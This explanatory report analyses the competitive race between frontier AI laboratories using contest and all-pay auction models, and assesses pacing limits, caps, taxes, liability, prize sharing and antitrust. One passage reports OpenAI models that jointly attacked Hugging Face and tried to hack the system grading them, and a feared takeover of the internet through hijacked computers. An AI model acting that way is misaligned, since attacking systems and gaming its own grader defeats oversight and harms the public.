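With two laboratories, the required M falls from 8.3% to 5%, because each has only one rival to take the prize from and bears half the harm from its own speed. Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories, so the difference between 75% and 53% comes entirely from their incentives. A single laboratory would choose the same pace as the common rule.

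Even a research share of 0.06% would eventually exceed a laboratory's entire original capacity, because 69 months of doubling would multiply that capacity almost 3,000 times. Gan assumes this growth, but investors might not pay for six years of it if models improved so slowly.

The common rule is also best only for the laboratories. It does not account for how much customers would gain from having better AI sooner, or how much a catastrophe would harm everyone else.

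### What audits could change

The accord leaves each laboratory free to choose its research share, so in Gan's model the required M is still 8.3%. Audits could make AI safer if they led laboratories to do more safety research. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%.

By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46% if the laboratories had kept their research share at 50%. But they respond to the lower danger by putting all the remaining 75% of their capacity into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%.

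A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a very large improvement. But the accord does not guarantee it, because it sets no minimum for safety research.

The model leaves out the most direct way an audit could help, which is by finding a fault that a laboratory then fixes. Repairs can also take time, as they did during OpenAI's second pause. If audits delayed all three laboratories by a month, they would act like a small common rule and raise the chance of survival from 25% to about 27%. But the accord does not require a company to stop training while it fixes a fault. The company does not have to publish the audit either, so its rivals may never learn what the auditor found.

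Making the four layers law would add penalties for skipping an audit. It would still leave each company to choose its own speed.

### When one laboratory holds back

If one laboratory alone adopts a lower research share, the others slow down only a little.

| Its research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
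| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even the most extreme restraint by one laboratory achieves only 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The laboratory that holds back has almost no chance of winning the prize, but its two rivals still compete with each other, so the M they require falls only from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

A laboratory also loses by restraining itself alone. After allowing for the danger and for time, each laboratory in the example expects about 24 when all three race. If only one adopts the 0.06% share, its expected value falls to about 19, while each rival's rises to about 51. Under a common rule, each would expect about 79.

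A voluntary promise by all three laboratories to keep to the common pace would not last in the model either. A laboratory that broke it and finished a month early would gain 2.75% and lose less than 0.1% from the extra danger. The laboratories in Gan's model choose only once, so they cannot punish a rival for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms can watch each other and respond, voluntary pacing sometimes holds.

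### Publishing every finding at once

The race would also end if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from the same knowledge and finish together, so none could improve its chance of winning by doing more research.

Publication also makes each laboratory take account of the whole danger. When findings are secret, a laboratory that does more research gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but counts only a third of the added danger. When findings are public, its extra research brings everyone's finish forward by only a third as much and still adds a third of the danger. This restores the proportion between benefit and danger, so the laboratories choose an average research share of 0.06%, as they would under the common rule.

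This works fully only if the laboratories publish all their findings immediately. If findings stayed secret for three months, a laboratory could get three months ahead and raise its chance of winning from 33% to 38.5%. Never publishing some research would bring back more of the contest.

Gan doesn't consider that publishing would also help foreign competitors. He leaves out the misuse of published methods too, since the catastrophe in the model is the developers losing control.

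### Where the numbers come from

Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their capacity into capability research and found that M is 8.25% at that speed. He subtracted the 0.75% that time preference and harm to others can explain, and attributed the remaining 7.5% to the contest. That is how strong a contest would have to be to produce the assumed speed. Gan did not measure the strength of the contest in any market, so the calculation does not show that such a contest exists.

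The 18 months and the 75% risk are also judgements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also refitted the model with a risk of 25%.

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| M required by a racing laboratory | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
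| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At 25% risk, the contest has to account for only about 1 percentage point of the required M. A laboratory that finished a year early would then win about 36% of the time, instead of 55%. The contest looks about eight times weaker, although Gan changed only the assumed risk, not the customers or competitors. A better estimate would need evidence on how much business a laboratory gains by releasing a model months before its rivals.

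The lower rows of the table divide the gap in risk between racing and the common rule into the part caused by the contest and the part caused by harm that falls on others. In the 75% case, removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. If each laboratory instead first had to count all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the gap.

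The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Because of the contest, a laboratory loses 2.5% from a month's delay, and this becomes 7.5% in the required M only because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger. Either cause alone would leave the research share at about 3% or less in the 75% case.

In Gan's model, if the risk is below about 12%, laboratories would race even if finishing first earned them nothing. At 10%, a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% needed to justify the delay given time preference and harm to others, so laboratories would put more than half their capacity into capability research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

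The case for a common rule depends on a different assumption, that safety research steadily makes later AI less dangerous. Gan set the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, going slowly would only expose everyone to dangerous AI for longer, and even laboratories under a common rule would choose full speed.

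## Limits, taxes, liability and antitrust: proposals to change the race

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on how fast frontier AI may advance. The White House Accord had not included such limits. Contest theory calls a ceiling on how much any contestant may spend, or how far it may advance, a bid cap. A cap set at the wrong level can increase total spending on the contest. Taxes, liability and prize sharing avoid that problem but have others, and an agreement among the laboratories may break antitrust law.

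### What the laboratories proposed

Employees began the campaign for a slower pace. Senior executives also signed the employees' July statement on pacing AI, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many in the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

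*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the employees' slogan in September. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also pointed to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. They had worked as a group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

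*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

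In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this far too little, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. A wait of 14 days for each would then add at most 12 weeks, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

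Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

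They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had published OpenAI's scores a week earlier, although the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's scores and an offer to collaborate, but he had doubts about basing a limit on perplexity.

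### When a cap raises spending

The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in a 1998 study of political lobbying that a cap on bids can raise total spending in an all-pay auction. If a prize is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the challenger, and there is no cap, the challenger spends nothing 60% of the time and the two spend an average of 28 in total.

Now suppose neither may spend more than 18. The challenger can pay 18 for an even chance at 40, which is worth 20, so it always joins in. The leader cannot outspend it and would lose by spending less, so both spend 18, for a total of 36. The challenger used to stay out because the leader could always outbid it, which the cap now prevents.

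| Cap on each company | Total spending, prizes of 100 and 40 | Total spending, prizes of 100 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 100 |
| 40 | 28 | 80 |
| 30 | 28 | 60 |
| 18 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

If the prize is worth 100 to one competitor and 40 to the other, a cap raises average spending only if it lies between 14 and 20. A looser cap leaves average spending unchanged, and a tighter one lowers it. If the prize is worth the same to both, no cap can raise spending, because neither competitor was discouraged by the other's advantage in the first place.

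The cap of 18 also cuts the leader's expected profit from 60 to 32 and raises the challenger's from zero to 2. A company that has fallen behind therefore has a selfish reason to favour limits. That motive may have influenced Altman and Brockman, who made their proposal when OpenAI's revenue had stalled and Anthropic had the stronger model. But Amodei asked for limits while Anthropic was ahead.

A cap may also draw more companies into the race. Two leaders that each value the prize at 100 would normally keep out a third company that values it at 40. If nobody could spend more than 12, the third company would join, because it would pay 12 for a one-in-three chance at 40, which is worth about 13. Total spending would be 36 instead of 24, still far below the 100 that the leaders would spend without a cap. With ten companies that all valued the prize at 100, even a cap of 9 would reduce the total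 only to 90.

### Limits that companies can work around

Che and Gale's cap is absolute, but in 2006 the economists David Wettstein and Todd Kaplan studied caps that contestants can exceed at an extra cost, such as a fine. If that cost is the same for everyone, total outlays are the same as without a cap, so this kind of cap can't raise them. Suppose that in the contest where the prize is worth 100 to one company and 40 to the other, each company pays double for every unit of computing above 18. Together they still spend 28 on average, but they get only about 24 units of computing.

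A perplexity limit would probably cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

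Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each may spend no more than 40 on pretraining, and a dollar of reinforcement learning adds half as much capability as a dollar of pretraining. Each company still spends 50 on average, the same as without the limit, whereas a cap of 40 on all spending would have saved 20 in total. But each company's average capability falls from 50 to 41. The laboratories say they want slower progress, so a pretraining limit can still be useful even if companies shift their spending to reinforcement learning.

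It is uncertain how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If closed models behave in the same way, a limit could at most halve the rate of progress. Progress might slow less than this because laboratories would put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover, or more because some open models probably learned from closed ones whose pretraining was still improving.

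A laboratory could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read the training data and methods to catch subtler ones.

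More seriously, a laboratory can keep finding better training methods while the limit holds and save them for later. If the limit ends, or one company breaks it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to where they would have been. In an all-pay auction, those saved methods are bids the company has made but not yet revealed. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time, but they would prefer a limit that also restricted research on training methods.

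Altman and Brockman's condition for passing each limit could change what laboratories compete over. If each laboratory could pass a limit as soon as it showed that its safeguards were sufficient, the first to do so would gain a lead. Safety research would become part of each laboratory's bid, but each would also have a reason to offer the weakest evidence that the checker would accept. If the limit rose for everyone at the same time, no laboratory would gain a lead by finishing first, but each could leave the safety work to its rivals.

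### Whether limits protect incumbents

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a regulator would create long queues for model approval and handicap the United States against China. He argues that AI is too powerful to centralise, and says Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute. Fortune (2026), which quotes Sacks, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complains that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors.

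In the all-pay auction, the fixed cost of complying with rules hurts newcomers more than the limits themselves do. A cap makes it easier for a weaker company to compete. But suppose there is no cap, the prize is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the challenger, and each company must spend 20 on tests and audits before it can compete. The challenger then takes part 20% of the time, down from 40% without the fixed cost, and its chance of winning falls from 20% to 15%. Exempting small laboratories would avoid this, as long as they remained too small to be dangerous.

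Sacks's point about China is harder to answer. If the cap of 18 applied only to the leader, a challenger could guarantee a win by spending slightly more than 18, and in equilibrium it would win 96% of the time. Chinese laboratories are too far behind to take the lead within three months, but a much longer limit could let them catch up. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

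### Removing or breaking up the leader

Governments can also change who competes. In 1993 Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found that a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who most wants to win. They called this the exclusion principle.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the leader and 60 to each of two challengers, and only one challenger competes. That challenger and the leader spend a total of 48. If the government removes the leader, the two challengers spend a total of 60, because they are equals and the leader's advantage no longer discourages them.

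The effect of removing the leader depends on how close the other companies are behind it. If the third company valued the prize at 40, removing the leader would cut spending from 48 to about 33. Spending would rise only if the third company valued the prize at more than about 52.

Breaking up the leader can have an even larger effect. If each half valued the prize at 50, the two challengers would become joint favourites and spend 60 between them. If each half still valued the prize at 100, the halves would spend 100 between them. Competition authorities usually break up a dominant company to increase competition. Here the added competition would take the form of more spending on the race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a closer race also leads teams to take fewer precautions.

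A leader that holds back alone can have a similar effect. If delays erased Anthropic's advantage over two rivals with prizes of 60, total spending would rise from 48 to 60. This gives Amodei a reason to want a law that applies to everyone.

### A tax on computing power

A tax at the same rate for every company avoids the perverse effect of a cap. With a 25% tax, two equal rivals competing for a prize worth 100 still spend 100 in total, but 20 goes to the government and they buy only 80 units of computing. If the prize is worth 100 to one company and 40 to the other, they buy 22.4 units instead of 28. In a war of attrition with a prize of 100, the tax raises the cost of staying in from 10 to 12.5 a year, so the first company drops out after four years on average instead of five.

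Companies have good reason to prefer a cap to the tax. Both measures cut computing to 80 units, but two equal rivals each expect a profit of 10 under a cap of 40 and nothing under the tax. That may help explain why laboratories have asked for limits and not for taxes.

The right tax rate depends on how much of the current investment is excessive. In the market used earlier to illustrate the Bank for International Settlements' estimate, two rivals invest $225 billion and the efficient amount is $100 billion. At the efficient level, another $1 billion of investment earns the investor $1.5 billion, so a 50% tax would make both companies stop there. In the version with less elastic demand, the tax would have to be about 120%. But if customers gained enough beyond what they paid, the rivals would already be investing the right amount, and any tax would do harm.

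A tax on chips is fairly simple to collect because the government only has to count them, whereas Naudé and Dimitri's tax would require it to measure how friendly an AGI is. But companies could build data centres in countries without the tax, or spend more on researchers who find ways to use fewer chips. A tax on all chips would also make it more expensive to serve customers. The government could tax only the chips used for training, but inspectors would then have to know what each machine was doing.

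### Making the deployer pay

Liability works on the decision to deploy. In David Tan's model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two contestants race to deploy AGI, which costs the first to do so I. With probability π the AGI is safe and yields V, of which the other contestant gets a share S. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them D. The contestant that deploys first expects

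(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

and the other expects

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a contestant compares them. With I at 10, π at 0.8, D at 100 and S at zero, a contestant deploys once V reaches 12.5. But V must reach 37.5 to cover the deployer's own expected loss, and 62.5 to cover both contestants' losses. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region", because contestants deploy there even though they expect a loss. Doubling D to 200 raises the top of the region to 62.5, while contestants still deploy at 12.5.

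A penalty that only the deployer pays does not cancel out, so it would delay deployment. If a company had to pay an extra 200 (2D) for deploying an unsafe AGI, it would wait to deploy until V reached 62.5, which is best for the two contestants together. With a penalty of 100, it would wait until V reached 37.5. The penalty would have to be larger if there were more contestants or if the public's losses counted too.

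Tan accepts that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that no court would be left to collect it. He therefore recommends that companies post a deposit and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. This deposit could be much smaller than 2D. A penalty of 200 that a company has a 20% chance of paying costs it 40 on average, so a deposit of 40 that it is certain to lose if it deploys uncertified is an equally strong deterrent. But a company could get its deposit back by finding a lenient certifier.

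Tan also predicts that a disaster short of extinction would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The pauses of 2026 only partly support this prediction. Training soon resumed, but OpenAI and Anthropic now both want limits.

### Sharing the prize

A contestant is in less of a hurry if it also gains when its rival wins. In Tan's example, giving the loser 40% of V has the same effect as a penalty of 200, and makes both contestants wait until V reaches 62.5. In an all-pay auction between equal contestants for a prize of 100, giving the loser 40% of the prize cuts total spending from 100 to 20.

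The effect of sharing the winnings depends on who receives them. The original windfall clause was a promise by AI companies to use part of any enormous profits to benefit humanity as a whole. If the winner in Tan's example gave 40% of V to the public and nothing to its rival, contestants would deploy once V reached about 21. Each would still hurry to avoid losing, because the loser would still get nothing.

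A company that had promised to pay the losers might refuse once it had won decisively. Shareholdings are easier to enforce because the owners already have them. Alphabet and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so both gain something if it wins. A promise to pay every loser would also attract companies that entered only to collect a share.

### When slowing down together is illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026) warned in June that this law might prevent the coordinated, verifiable pause that Anthropic had suggested. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

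He had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower development. Plaintiffs in such cases generally have to show an actual agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Companies can also legally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

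An actual agreement would be harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that the association could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Laboratories that agreed to slow down would make a similar argument. Even so, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

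Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down, because rivals can profit from slowing down together even if AI is perfectly safe. Two equal rivals that would spend a total of 100 in an all-pay auction could agree to spend 10 each and save 80. A court therefore cannot tell a safety agreement from a cartel by lower spending and higher profits alone.

The difference is the harm that the agreement prevents. If the two rivals agree to cut their combined investment from $225 billion to $100 billion, their joint profit rises from $75 billion to $100 billion. If customers get two dollars of value for each dollar they pay, they lose $100 billion, so society is $75 billion worse off. To be worthwhile, the agreement would have to prevent at least $75 billion in expected damage. That would mean lowering the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by at least 0.75 percentage points.

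The terms of an agreement also help to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. A cartel raises prices or limits what customers can buy. Laboratories that wanted only safety could keep competing on price, sell any model they had already shown to be safe, admit newcomers on equal terms and let an independent body decide when to lift the limit.

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait alone, so it required no agreement with competitors. Pachocki's plan comes closer to an agreement that could raise antitrust concerns, because each laboratory would make its own commitment but the limits would be the same for all. A law setting the limits would avoid this problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other.

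### The measures compared

The effects on spending in the table come from the all-pay auction, while those on safety are more a matter of judgement.

| Measure | Total spending | Number of contestants | Safety | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on spending | Falls between equals, can rise if one company is ahead | Can rise | Slower progress but a closer race | Inspectors need access to every company's accounts |
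| Perplexity limit | About the same, with more on reinforcement learning | Can rise as others catch up | Slower progress, with a possible jump when the limit ends | Auditors must read training data and methods |
| Wait before AI helps build AI | Little change | Little change | Slightly more time for testing | Evaluators must watch how companies use models internally |
| Removing or breaking up the leader | Rises if the others are close together | Falls by one, or rises after a break-up | Probably worse | Courts can order it, but slowly |
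| Tax on computing | Same outlay, fewer chips | Little change between equals | Slower progress, no direct reward for care | Easy for chips at home, hard for those abroad |
| Liability with a deposit | Falls if it makes winning less valuable | Falls if small companies cannot raise the deposit | Better if certificates are reliable | Good for money already deposited, poor for anything more |
| Sharing the prize with rivals | Falls sharply | Rises if newcomers can claim a share | Better, because losing costs less | A winner may refuse to pay, and antitrust law may forbid it |
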